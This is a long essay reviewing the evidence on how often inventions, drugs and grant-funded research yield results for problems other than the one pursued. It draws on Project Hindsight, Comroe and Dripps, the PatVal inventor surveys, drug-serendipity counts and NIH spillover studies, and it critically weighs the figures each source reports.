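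Hindsight's teams had found only two cases, the transistor and its relatives and the thermal battery, where recent science gave engineers a fundamentally new way to do something. Otherwise scientists had mostly explained things that engineers were already using. Lyons and colleagues disagreed. They thought that basic research directly supplied the foundations of the new systems, but that most of it was finished well before each weapons programme began. They also noted that most of the Defense Department's research, including much that it called basic, was driven by problems.

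The new study didn't update the 0.3% figure, because it sorted events by who did the work and not by whether those people had a use in mind. Lyons and Chait, who co-wrote it, also had reasons to like its findings. Lyons had run the Army Research Laboratory, Chait had managed Army laboratories, and one of the study's main recommendations was that the Army should keep its laboratories strong.

### Comroe and Dripps on heart and lung medicine

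Hindsight had political effects long before its final report appeared. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reports that commissioned research became fashionable in the United States. The trend worried Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, who doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine. They spent years on their own study and published it in *Science* in 1976.

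Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. The top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. They identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances needed to reach their current state, then examined about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 key ones. They counted an article as clinically oriented if its author mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease, other than in speculation at the end. By that test, 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented.

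The more famous figure is that 62% of the key research was basic. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whether or not a disease was the reason for looking. Grant and colleagues reprint the full breakdown:

| Type of research | Share |
|---|---|
| Basic, not clinically oriented | 37% |
| Basic, clinically oriented | 25% |
| Other clinically oriented studies | 21% |
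| Development or engineering for clinical use | 11% |
| Development or engineering for research use | 4% |
| Review or synthesis | 2% |

The 62% is the sum of the first two rows. The second row covers research by people who wanted to understand a mechanism and had a disease in mind, so it belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Only the first row, at 37%, is close to undirected research as defined here. Even this may be a little high, since some of those authors may have had a practical purpose they didn't mention.

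The share of key articles that were not clinically oriented also varied a lot between advances. It was only about 16% for the prevention of polio and 17% for surgery on blood vessels, but about 56% for new diagnostic methods, drugs for high blood pressure and oral diuretics. The average over the ten advances would therefore be a poor predictor of the share for another advance.

Most of the key articles also supplied part of what an advance needed. For open-heart surgery, those parts included anaesthesia, drugs that stop blood clotting, methods for restarting the heart, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs during the operation, and knowledge of blood groups.

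### What happened when others checked

In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, published a critique that called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. They had not said how they chose the first 40 physicians, how many people they had asked in total, or how they counted the votes. Smith wanted bigger and better studies.

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the method for research on intensive care for newborn babies, and found that they couldn't. One difficulty was deciding what counted as an essential body of knowledge. A strict definition gave much the same history every time, from a basic discovery through animal experiments to trials in people, while a looser one let the list of essential knowledge grow without end. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women about to deliver early helped their babies' lungs, but the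 treatment became standard only after researchers pooled the results of many trials, so the statistics of pooling trials counted as essential too.

Grant and colleagues also had no repeatable way to decide which papers were key. The original study had the same problem, since outside reviewers picked an average of 8.4 key articles from each list, while Comroe and Dripps picked 6.7. Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study, as published, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

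Some of these criticisms don't affect a more modest claim that Comroe and Dripps made. They didn't question Hindsight's results for weapons, but wrote that they could show politicians had been wrong to apply those results to medicine. That conclusion doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 62%, but it does require a dependable way to choose and label the articles, and they never described one.

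Grant and colleagues then tried something more mechanical. They surveyed British staff who cared for newborns about the most important advances and chose five, including breathing machines, steroids before birth, and artificial surfactant, a substance that stops premature babies' lungs from collapsing. For each advance they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most often, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. They classed a paper as basic if it appeared in a journal that mostly published basic research. In the oldest generation, they reported, between 2% and 21% of the papers were basic, far below 62%. (Their own table gives 23% for steroids.)

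This comparison is weaker than it looks because between 34% and 55% of the papers in the oldest generation were in journals that had no classification, and Grant and colleagues left these in the total. Without them, the share of basic research ranges from 3% for ultrasound to 39% for surfactant. The high end is close to the 37% that Comroe and Dripps found for basic research with no clinical aim. Judging a paper by its journal is also crude. In addition, an expert found that a fifth of the newest steroid papers they checked were irrelevant. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into the results.

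The time window is a problem here too, because four generations of citations went back only 13 to 21 years, measured between the middle dates of the newest and oldest papers. The share of basic research rose from 8% in the newest generation to 21% in the oldest for surfactant, and from 11% to 23% for steroids. Both shares might well have kept rising in earlier generations. But the rise was not universal, since the share for ultrasound and intravenous feeding stayed at a few per cent throughout.

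The history of the steroid treatment also includes something close to a by-product solution. In the 1960s Graham Liggins was studying how hormones trigger labour in sheep. He noticed that lambs born early after the hormone treatment had lungs full of air, while many untreated lambs died because they couldn't breathe properly. He published this in 1969, and by 1972 the treatment had been tested in a trial in pregnant women. Grant and colleagues date its widespread use to 1999, 30 years after Liggins published his finding. The decisive observation came from work on a different question, but most of the remaining work was directed research and the slow process of persuading doctors.

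### Old ingredients and recent steps

The studies agree more about when undirected research contributed than about how much it contributed overall. Undirected research usually accounts for a larger share of the older steps, while directed research accounts for most of the recent ones. Even Hindsight fits this pattern. Fewer than 16% of its technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest used nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The engineers constantly relied on the work of people like Newton, Ohm and Maxwell, but Hindsight's teams didn't count it because the engineers had learned it from textbooks.

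This helps to explain how Bush's followers and his critics could both feel vindicated. Tracing an innovation back far enough leads to people who had no idea it was coming, but most of the people involved in the last ten or fifteen years before it worked were trying to build it or something like it.

These studies give little reason to expect undirected research done today to solve a problem that needs an answer within ten years, though it may be what people need in 2050. In TRACES, whose sponsor had a strong incentive to make non-mission research look good, only about 15% of the non-mission research took place in the last decade before the innovation. A funder who needs an answer soon would do better to pay people to apply what is already known and to search deliberately for what is missing.

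That advice assumes that more directed work would have had a fair chance of succeeding. These studies can't show that, because they all started from innovations that worked and didn't count the directed projects that failed or the undirected research that never helped anyone. They also rarely record whether the person who took the final step was working on the problem it solved. Surveys of inventors and histories of individual drugs come closer to answering that question, because they record what people were looking for when they found what worked.

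## How many inventions and drugs came from work aimed at something else?

Inventors usually remember what a project was for, so several teams have asked them. In the largest European survey, PatVal, researchers at six universities questioned the inventors of 9,017 patents that the European Patent Office had granted between 1993 and 1997. Its final report is PatVal-EU's *The Value of European Patents* (2005). The inventors chose which of several descriptions best fitted how their invention came about. The survey's *Annex II. Survey Results* gives their answers, shown here for all six countries and for three of them.

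| How the invention came about | All six | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of a research project | 37.0% | 27.6% | 43.7% | 53.5% |
| Expected by-product of a project | 11.2% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Unexpected by-product of a project | 11.2% | 15.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Idea from normal work, later developed in a project | 19.5% | 13.2% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| Inspiration or normal work, with no project | 13.4% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
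| Other or no answer | 7.7% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 12.6% |

Unexpected by-products made up 11.2% of the inventions. About a third of the inventions started outside research, with an idea from ordinary work or a moment of inspiration, and a research funder can reasonably leave those out. Of the remaining 5,349, which came directly from a research project, 62% were what the project was aiming for, 19% were expected by-products and 19% were unexpected ones.

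Including expected by-products raises the rate from 19% to 38%. They fit the definition used here because the project had a different main target, but counting them is a judgement call. If a team expects a second result, someone could have funded that result directly. The 19% is therefore closer to what people mean when they say that nobody could have planned a discovery.

The rate also varies a lot by country. Unexpected by-products made up 16.6% of patents in the Netherlands and 15.5% in Germany, but only 3.2% in France and 3.0% in Spain. The Spanish sample had just 269 patents, eight of them unexpected by-products, so chance might explain some of that. The French sample had 1,486. Different industries may account for part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that German projects produce surprises five times as often as French ones. French inventors were much more likely to say that the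 idea had come from their normal work and then gone into a project. My guess would be that

 inventors with similar, rather messy histories ticked different boxes, perhaps because each country's questionnaire put the question a little differently. If so, the 19% has a wide margin of error. The same calculation gives 26% for Germany and 6% for France.

Even an accurate rate would cover mostly modest inventions. About 31% of them took three person-months of work or less. The survey also doesn't record how much an invention differed from the project's target, or whether anybody had been looking for it. A chemist who tried to make a paint stick better and instead made one that dried faster could fairly have called it an unexpected by-product, but it would hardly count as a hard problem solved by unrelated research. These by-products also came from projects that had a main target, so they resemble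 Yaqub's Walpolian discoveries and are not evidence for research without a target.

The inventors also rated the sources of their knowledge. About 31% called customers or users very important, 20% said the same of scientific literature, and only 7% of university laboratories. Half had not used university laboratories. These ratings probably understate how much the inventors relied on older science, since few people think of a textbook they read as students as a source for a patent. But they suggest that most of the inventors were working on problems closely tied to a practical need.

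### The claim that half of all patents are accidents

PatVal is better known for a figure that isn't in its table. Kennedy (2016) used the survey to claim, in the *New York Times* article *How to Cultivate the Art of Serendipity*, that "an incredible 50 percent of patents" came from a process that could be described as serendipitous. ScienceAlert wrote that half of all registered inventions "arise unexpectedly". A post on Low's blog (2016) went further and said that roughly half of all inventions began while people were working on something else.

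Expected and unexpected by-products together make up 22% of the patents, well short of half. Adding every invention that began with inspiration or ordinary work brings the total to 55%, or 44% without the expected by-products. So the claim that about half of inventions were accidents holds only if nearly anything that wasn't the stated goal of a research project counts as an accident.

That definition is too loose to be useful here. Suppose a machine operator gets tired of a valve that keeps jamming and designs a better one. Inventing isn't the operator's job, and there was no research project, but the operator had a problem and solved it. Some of the other cases are playful. Kennedy's article opens with Steve Hollinger, an inventor who threw a camera at a pile of pillows for fun, liked the blurry picture, and later built a video camera that people can throw. The survey can't show how many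 inventions were of each kind.

### American and Japanese inventors

Nagaoka and Walsh (2009), in *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, asked inventors in those two countries much the same question. They chose inventions important enough that someone had obtained a patent in the United States and also applied for one in Japan and Europe. They received answers about 1,919 American patents and 3,658 Japanese ones. Between a fifth and a quarter of the inventors they contacted replied, though the respondents' patents looked much like the rest.

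In both countries about half the inventions were the target of a research project. Unexpected by-products made up 11 to 12% in the United States and about 3.5% in Japan. If we again leave out inventions that began outside research, the shares rise to about 16% and 5%.

Japanese inventors reported far more expected by-products than American inventors did, 23% against 12%. Adding the unexpected ones brings the totals to about 27% for Japan and 24% for the United States. Inventors in the two countries therefore produced by-products at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in whether they said they had expected them. Nagaoka and Walsh suggest that firms in the two countries may plan the scope of their projects differently. Inventors may also disagree about what counts as expected.

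Their survey allows a partial test of the idea that freer research produces more surprises, and the support it provides is rather weak. They asked about each project's business purpose. Some projects were meant to improve an existing business, while others were meant to strengthen the firm's general technology without a particular product line in mind. In Japan, 9% of the inventions from general technology projects were unexpected by-products, compared with 4% from projects for an existing business. In the United States there was hardly any difference, even though general technology projects produced three times as large a share of inventions there as in Japan.

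### Are the accidental inventions worth more?

Inventors also rated unexpected by-products as less valuable than the inventions their projects were aimed at. Nagaoka and Walsh asked them to rank the economic value of their patents against others in the same field. Among American inventions that were the target of a project, 15% ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.5% of unexpected by-products. More than half of the by-products ranked in the bottom half. Unexpected by-products made up about 12% of the American patents but only around 5% of those ranked in the top tenth.

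In Japan, by contrast, 13% of the unexpected by-products ranked in the top tenth, the same share as for targeted inventions. American inventions that involved no research project also did well, with 18% in the top tenth. The inventors ranked their own work, but the rankings aren't arbitrary, since other patents cited the highly ranked inventions more often.

*From accidents to assets*, a more recent paper by Grimpe, Hoisl and colleagues, compares planned and serendipitous inventions among 8,530 patents from 20 countries. The serendipitous inventions were less likely to have a strong technological impact, to become products that a firm could sell, or to help it block competitors, but firms were more likely to earn money by licensing them to others.

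The licensing result makes sense if accidental inventions often suit another company's business better than the inventor's. A charity or government may not care which company uses a result, in which case it loses little if the original firm doesn't turn it into a product. Poor fit doesn't explain the weaker technological impact as easily. These findings are also averages over thousands of patents, which a discovery like penicillin would barely move, so they can't rule out Yaqub's suggestion that a handful of undirected discoveries matter more than all the small ones.

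### Luck in famous papers

Counts of famous scientific papers cover only large successes, by design. The 8.3% figure for Citation Classics comes from a count that Juan Miguel Campanario published in 1996. According to McCay-Peet and Wells (2017), scientists reported in 17 of 205 commentaries that chance or luck had played a part in the research.

Those scientists were telling the story of a paper and hadn't necessarily been asked about luck. Some may have left it out, so the 8.3% could be too low as a rate of luck. It could also be too high as a rate of by-product solutions, because the count may include Mertonian luck.

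### Drugs found by luck

The intended problem is easier to identify for drugs, since a drug treats some condition and its developers usually had one in mind. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, tried to count the drugs that owed something to luck. They collected stories from three books and one scientific paper, then matched them to a database of 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs.

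The study found 84 such drugs, or 5.8% of the total. Of these, 31 came from an event in a laboratory. The other 53 were developed for one condition and turned out in the clinic to help with another. Dramamine, for example, began as an antihistamine and became a travel sickness remedy after a chance observation by a trial participant.

The usually quoted figure of 24% also includes 263 chemical relatives of those 84 drugs. For cancer drugs, adding the relatives raises the count from 13 to 31 out of 88, or from 15% to 35%. (Ross and colleagues cite this article for a rate of 33%.) But chemists who modify a drug found by luck to make a better one generally know what they are trying to treat. The list includes 21 relatives of penicillin, such as amoxicillin. In the terms used here, Fleming's discovery was an ingredient of those later drugs, and making them was directed work.

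The 5.8% is shaky too. Four sources can't cover the history of 1,437 drugs, and any drug without a story in them counted as planned, which makes the figure too low. One of the books is called *Happy Accidents*, so the study also relied on people who were looking for lucky discoveries. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues wrote that all of their clinical cases, and many of the laboratory ones, were accidental ways of reaching an end someone was already seeking. If that were true, few of the 84 would be by-product solutions. But the claim doesn't seem right for Dramamine, and it conflicts with their own description of the clinical group.

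### Drugs reused on purpose

Researchers may discover a drug's second use by noticing an unexpected effect while studying something else, as happened with Viagra, or by deliberately testing existing compounds against a disease they want to treat. The drug's history looks similar in both cases, because a compound made for one purpose is now used for another. But the lessons for a funder are nearly opposite. Deliberate testing is directed research that starts from an old compound, and a funder can pay for more of it.

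A count can easily mix up lucky and deliberate discoveries, as the leukaemia drug imatinib shows. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues put it on their list of lucky clinical discoveries. Kesselheim (2015), in *The Role of Public Funding in the Development of Transformative Drugs*, describes a much more deliberate search. Earlier research had pointed to an overactive enzyme in one form of leukaemia. Brian Druker set out to show that blocking the enzyme would treat the disease, tried compounds from a drug company's library, and found that imatinib was active.

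Kesselheim also led a study of where the most important drugs come from. His team asked clinical leaders in 15 specialties, at 30 leading American medical centres, which drugs of the previous 25 years had transformed their fields. The doctors narrowed more than 400 products down to 26 drugs or classes of drugs. The team traced the origins of each one using patents, papers and interviews with its developers. This is a better way to choose cases than starting from stories about luck, because the doctors judged the drugs by their importance and not by how they were found.

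*The roles of academia, rare diseases, and repurposing* (2015) reports that nine of the 26, or 35%, were repurposed from products developed for another condition. Ten, or 38%, were first developed for rare diseases and later proved useful much more widely. Those ten are good examples of spillovers, but they also solved the problem their developers started with.

The 35% counts chance observations and deliberate tests together, so it doesn't measure how often discoveries were lucky. Even a chance observation usually needs a lot of directed work afterwards. *Drug Repurposing Approaches for the Treatment of Influenza Viral Infection* reports that some of the best-known repurposed drugs began with a chance observation that researchers then evaluated systematically. The share of the 26 whose decisive step came from work on another problem could therefore be well below 35%. Linking drugs back to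 research grants gives a higher figure. In the study by Sampat that Jotwell reviews, nearly half were connected to a grant in a different disease area, but such a grant may have supplied only part of what led to the drug.

### Antidepressants before and after the first lucky ones

López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, deal with some of these difficulties by judging a drug's original finding and its later development separately. Luck can play a part in both stages, only the first, only the second, or neither. They applied this test to 20 newer antidepressants, using original papers, company documents and interviews.

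They classed all of the 20 except moclobemide and esketamine as planned throughout. Chemists at a company in Basel made moclobemide in 1972 while looking for drugs to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed that it blocked the same enzyme as some older antidepressants, and the company then developed it for depression. Esketamine is a form of ketamine, which began as an anaesthetic. People who took ketamine illegally provided the first sign that it could relieve depression.

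Two in 20 is 10%, but three of the planned drugs are close copies of older drugs. Escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image forms of citalopram, levomilnacipran is one of the forms of milnacipran, and desvenlafaxine is what the body turns venlafaxine into. Dropping those three changes the result only slightly, to two in 17, or 12%. Company records may also make a project look more planned than it was.

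The same group had found earlier that luck played a part in the discovery of most psychiatric drugs of the 1950s, including the first antidepressants. One reason for the change is that the lucky discoveries gave later researchers a target. In the 1960s, studies of imipramine and similar drugs showed that they stopped nerve cells from reabsorbing serotonin, a chemical messenger. In 1971 scientists at Eli Lilly formed a team to find a drug that did this more selectively, with less risk to the heart. They made 55 related compounds and in 1972 chose fluoxetine, later sold as Prozac. Their search was directed, but it depended on what researchers had learned from imipramine, which Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues list among the drugs discovered with the help of luck.

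Most of the planned antidepressants still act on the same few chemical messengers as the drugs of the 1950s. They are safer and easier to tolerate, which is what their developers were trying to achieve. New mechanisms have been found both by luck and by deliberate search. Esketamine, which acts on a different messenger called glutamate, is an example of luck. The developers of agomelatine started from the observation that depressed people often have disturbed daily rhythms, and deliberately looked for a compound that acts on the receptors for melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep.

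## How often do research grants produce results for other problems?

Inventor surveys and drug histories trace successes back to their origins. With grant records, researchers can instead start with everything a funder paid for, including projects that led nowhere, and look at what came out. This is closer to a funder's position, since a funder has to choose projects before anyone knows which will succeed.

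Most of this evidence comes from the NIH, which keeps detailed records of what its grants are for. The rates of spillover look high. In the largest study, 70% of papers touched on a subject that NIH had not listed for the grant. In another, about half of the patents that followed from extra NIH money belonged to a different disease area. However, an off-topic paper or a citation in a patent does not show that a problem was solved, and many spillovers provide only part of something that somebody else still has to make.

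The European Research Council's *Looking for one thing* (2017) describes two spillovers from its own grants. Achilleas Frangakis set out to study how cells interact with their surroundings, but instead learnt how neighbouring cells lock together like a zip to close a wound. Yael Hanein was building an artificial retina and also produced a very thin electrode that people can wear as a tattoo to record muscle movement. A count of spillovers gives each of these results the same weight as penicillin, even though the first is an advance in understanding and the uses suggested for the second, such as diagnosing Parkinson's disease, were still only possibilities.

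### How far papers stray from their grants

In 2008, at the request of Congress, the NIH began sorting its grants into official categories of diseases, conditions and research areas. It started with 212 categories and now has 293, and a grant can belong to several. The NIH doesn't sort the papers that come out of its grants, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program to do it, using grant summaries and the categories the NIH had chosen for them. They tried 11 algorithms, kept the one that came closest to the NIH's choices on a tenth of the grants held back for testing, and ran it on the papers' abstracts.

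Their data covered 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, worth $94.1 billion in total. The grants averaged about six categories each. Linking the grants to the papers they supported gave 1,251,826 grant-paper pairs. A category counted as unexpected if the program assigned it to the paper but the NIH had not assigned it to the grant. By that test, 70% of the papers had at least one unexpected category.

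Some of the categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and a paper that moves from one to the other hasn't really gone anywhere. Aslan and colleagues therefore grouped categories that often appear on the same grants into 32 clusters. This reduced the figure to 58%. They also reported how many papers had none of their grant's categories, which makes it possible to work out how many were partly on topic:

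| Paper's categories | NIH categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| All were in the grant | 30% | 42% |
| Some were in the grant and some were not | 57% | 47% |
| None was in the grant | 13% | 11% |

The same data give a spillover rate of 70% if a paper counts when any of its categories is unexpected, and 13% if all of them must be. Bush's followers can quote the first figure and disease advocates the second. Most papers had both expected and unexpected categories. On average, 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected, or 33% after merging, so a paper with five categories would typically share three with its grant. Someone with a diabetes grant who publishes on diabetes and kidney disease has produced a spillover, but has also done what the funder paid for.

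### How reliable are the 70% and the 13%?

On the held-back grants, the program scored 74% on a standard measure that penalises both wrong and missed categories. That is good for this kind of task, but the program could still assign many wrong categories. To see how much these errors mattered, Aslan and colleagues estimated how often the program was wrong when it assigned each category. They then randomly deleted unexpected categories from the papers at those rates, and repeated this 100 times. The share of papers with an unexpected category fell from 70% to 66%, or from 58% to 55% with merged categories.

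This correction assumes that the program is about as accurate on papers as on grants. It may well be less accurate on papers, because a grant summary describes a whole body of planned work and an abstract reports one result. But the correction also leaves out any unexpected categories that the program missed, and including them would raise the figures.

In a small check of the program's results, two expert reviewers read the summaries of 40 disease-focused grants and the abstract of one paper from each, in scrambled order, and assigned them to diseases in a standard international classification. Two pairs were excluded because one of the texts didn't fit any disease, which left 38. The program had found an unexpected disease category in 19 of these, and the reviewers agreed in 18 cases. They also thought the disease had changed in four of the other 19 pairs, which brought their total to 22,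 against the program's 19. A sample of 38 pairs is too small to establish an exact rate, but the result makes it unlikely that most of the changes the program found were errors.

Papers funded by several grants can make unexpected results look more common than they are. The 1.25 million pairs involve only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper appears about 1.7 times. If a paper on diabetes and heart disease draws on one grant for each, it has an unexpected category when paired with either grant, although the NIH deliberately paid for both subjects. Aslan and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Large grants also count for more, because they produce more papers. The average grant was worth about $1 million, but the average pair involved a grant worth nearly $4 million.

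Aslan and colleagues repeated the analysis on the most cited 10%, 5% and 1% of papers, and the results changed by 1.4% at most. The most cited papers were therefore off topic about as much as the rest, which we wouldn't expect if important results came mainly from off-topic research. This is some evidence against Yaqub's suggestion that a few undirected discoveries might matter more than many small ones. But citations are a crude measure of importance, and a discovery as important as penicillin could easily go undetected among the thousands of papers in the top 1%.

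### Was anyone surprised?

Aslan and colleagues judge whether a category is unexpected from the texts, and acknowledge that the researchers may have expected it. Applicants write a summary to win a grant, so they have reason to emphasise the disease that the funder cares about and leave out other uses they have in mind. Aslan and colleagues suggest that interviews and surveys could help establish which categories the researchers had not expected.

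Josie Coburn, a researcher at the Research on Research Institute, has since interviewed 21 biomedical scientists about why their work changed direction between grant and publication. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* (2025) reports that almost all of them mentioned serendipity and several mentioned failed experiments. But some changes had nothing to do with a discovery. Several interviewees described malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID. Any COVID papers from malaria grants would look like spillovers in a database, even though the researchers were working on COVID deliberately. A high rate of off-topic papers may therefore partly reflect directed research funded by grants for other topics.

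The interviewees also said that funders differ in how much they let researchers change their plans. One compared some funders to trains, which can only go to the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. A low spillover rate could therefore mean either that a funder's grants were well aimed or that its researchers weren't allowed to change direction.

According to Coburn, Aslan's study and two others from 2024, one on HIV and one on four diseases, show that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. That reads too much into the 70% figure. A paper's category is based on the topic of its abstract, and a paper can be about kidney disease without advancing treatment of the disease.

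### Why did commissioned grants stray slightly more?

Requests for applications produced the most targeted grants in the data. Aslan and colleagues found that papers from these grants were about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, after accounting for the NIH institute, the starting year, the grant's size and number of categories, and the time to publication. If scientists' free choice of topic produced the surprises, these papers should have been less likely to have an unexpected category.

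That difference is small compared with the overall rate of 70%. It falls to just under 3 points when the analysis also accounts for the main types of grant, and is about 3.5 points among the NIH's standard research grants alone, but it is in the same direction in every comparison. Other measures gave some support to the traditional view. The share of unexpected categories was about 3 points smaller in papers from disease-oriented grants. It was also slightly smaller in papers from clinical grants, although those papers were more likely to have at least one unexpected category.

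One likely reason for the result is that a request for applications can be broad. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request for countermeasures against a range of pathogens, including drug-resistant bacteria (Myers 2020, *The Elasticity of Science*). NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds. The director of its mental health institute also wanted the requests to support risky ideas that might do badly in ordinary review. Neither purpose requires researchers to stay on a narrow subject.

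Applicants may also stretch their existing research to fit the call, win the money and then publish much of what they would have published anyway. Those papers would count as off-topic, but they would reflect a failure of targeting, hardly serendipity. Aslan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they stress that their study is descriptive, so it can't show that a grant would have produced more off-topic papers if the NIH had commissioned it. But the study does make it hard to argue that funders will lose the spillovers if they name the topic.

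### What happens when a field gets money by luck

Counting papers also can't show that the grant made a difference, since the researchers might have found the money elsewhere. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by identifying fields that had received extra NIH money more or less by chance.

Their method relies on how the NIH awards grants. Committees organised by scientific subject, such as cell signalling, rank the applications. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then combines the rankings for its own diseases and funds the applications in order until its budget runs out. The last few applications funded are probably little better than the first few rejected, so a field with many applications near the cut-off can get more grants in one year than in the next by chance.

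To illustrate this, Azoulay and colleagues imagine five applications on cell signalling in cancer, worth $2 million each, that fall close to the cut-off. If funding near the cut-off were random, half would succeed on average, and the field would get $5 million. If only two succeed, the field gets $4 million, which is $1 million less than average because of bad luck. Their actual analysis used the 25 applications on each side of the cut-off and covered 14,085 combinations of disease area, scientific subject and year. They then examined whether companies later obtained more patents related to the fields that had received extra money by chance.

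An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents. This is a net figure, because it includes related patents that don't cite any NIH-funded paper. If the public money had merely replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves, the total wouldn't have risen.

Azoulay and colleagues also split the patents by disease area. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 more patents in the area that the NIH had funded and 2.2 in other areas, so about 60% were spillovers. An ordinary regression, which doesn't depend on luck near the cut-off, gave 2.7 and 2.3, or about 46% spillovers. All these estimates have wide margins of error, and in both cases the two groups add up to more than the estimated total, so the evidence can't support a more precise figure than "about half".

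The number of spillovers also depends on how Azoulay and colleagues assigned patents to research areas. They assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest number of the NIH-funded papers it cited. A patent on a cancer drug that mostly cited papers funded by another institute would therefore count as a spillover from cancer funding, even though the drug treats cancer. Some spillovers also come from research that was never specific to one disease. They give the example of the National Cancer Institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who study ageing. In that case, the institute's name is a poor guide to what the research was for.

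This study still provides the best evidence that money given to one area causes inventions in others. It can't show whether freer research does this better, because Azoulay and colleagues left out grants from requests for applications. Most of the patents also aren't for drugs on the market. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million produces about 0.05 more patents linked to approved drugs, and each approved drug has about eight patents. If each patent gets an eighth of the credit, the NIH funds roughly one drug for every $1.5 billion it spends, and its funding leads to about 400 private-sector patents for every approved drug. So although half of the patents are in other areas, the share of drugs in other areas could be very different.

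### Spillovers from energy grants

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) looked for spillovers outside medicine. The US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms for research on topics it announces in advance. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins a grant and others don't, which again creates funding differences that have little to do with how promising the technology is. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, explains that Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's announcements to classes of patents. This let them measure changes in patenting without relying on inventors to cite the research.

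For every patent the grant recipients produced, other people produced three more through spillovers. About 60% of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from the ones the department had targeted.

The three-to-one ratio counts inventions by other people, whether or not they were for other problems. If a firm with a grant for better batteries helps three competitors improve their batteries, an economist would count three spillovers, even though the department got exactly what it wanted. Only the patents in distant technologies are comparable to the NIH results. Those patents came from grants on topics a government department had chosen, so they are further evidence that targeted research has many side effects.

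### Do inventors cite basic research more?

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) followed 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, usually one owned by a university or hospital, but 31% produced a paper that a private-sector patent later cited. Less than 1% led directly to a patent on a marketed drug, while about 5% produced a paper cited in such a patent. Most of the NIH's influence on patents was therefore indirect, through papers that companies could read for free.

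Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. The rate was almost exactly the same for grants for research on patients as for other grants, and about the same for commissioned grants as for those that scientists had proposed themselves. Even research on simple organisms that wasn't aimed at any disease was almost as likely to be cited as research on more complex animals.

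The timing differed a little. Grants for research on patients eventually stopped gaining new links to drug patents, while grants for other research seemed to keep gaining them. This fits the TRACES finding that undirected research tends to contribute early. Otherwise, the study found that companies use basic research nearly as often as applied research. That is hard to explain for people who think basic research is a luxury, and also for followers of Bush, who would expect companies to use it more.

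However, a citation is weak evidence of a contribution. Patent applicants cite papers to meet legal requirements, and they may list research that had no influence on them. They may also leave out real influences, such as what an employee learnt while training in an NIH-funded laboratory. The study also doesn't record whether a patent that cited the research concerned the problem that the grant was for, so it compares the usefulness of basic and applied grants but can't supply a by-product rate.

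Counting indirect citations gives even higher numbers. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between papers and patents in a network of citations. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper but not by any patent is two steps away. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they could link 80% of papers that had been cited at least once to a later patent, a higher share than Jones had expected.

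The 80% figure shows that academic science is less cut off from invention than many people think. It doesn't show that 80% of papers were useful to an inventor, because the number of connected papers grows very fast with each citation step. If a patent cites one paper, and every paper cites 30 earlier ones with no overlap, then 30 papers are two steps from the patent, 900 are three steps away and 27,000 are four. Hardly any of those 27,000 would have been essential to the invention.

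### What it costs to move a scientist

Scientists don't like to change subject, which is a difficulty with naming topics more often, even though a funder can apparently name a topic without losing the spillovers. Myers studied how scientists responded to the NIH's requests for applications, using software that compared the wording of each request with their earlier papers. The software scored two documents as more similar if they shared unusual terms.

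Scientists mostly answered requests that were close to their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that being in the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a request had roughly 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. More money also attracted more applicants, but had much less effect than similarity.

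Myers used these choices to estimate that it would take about four times as much grant money to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation. The standard deviation here measures how much scientists' new proposals usually vary in their distance from their past work. An early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

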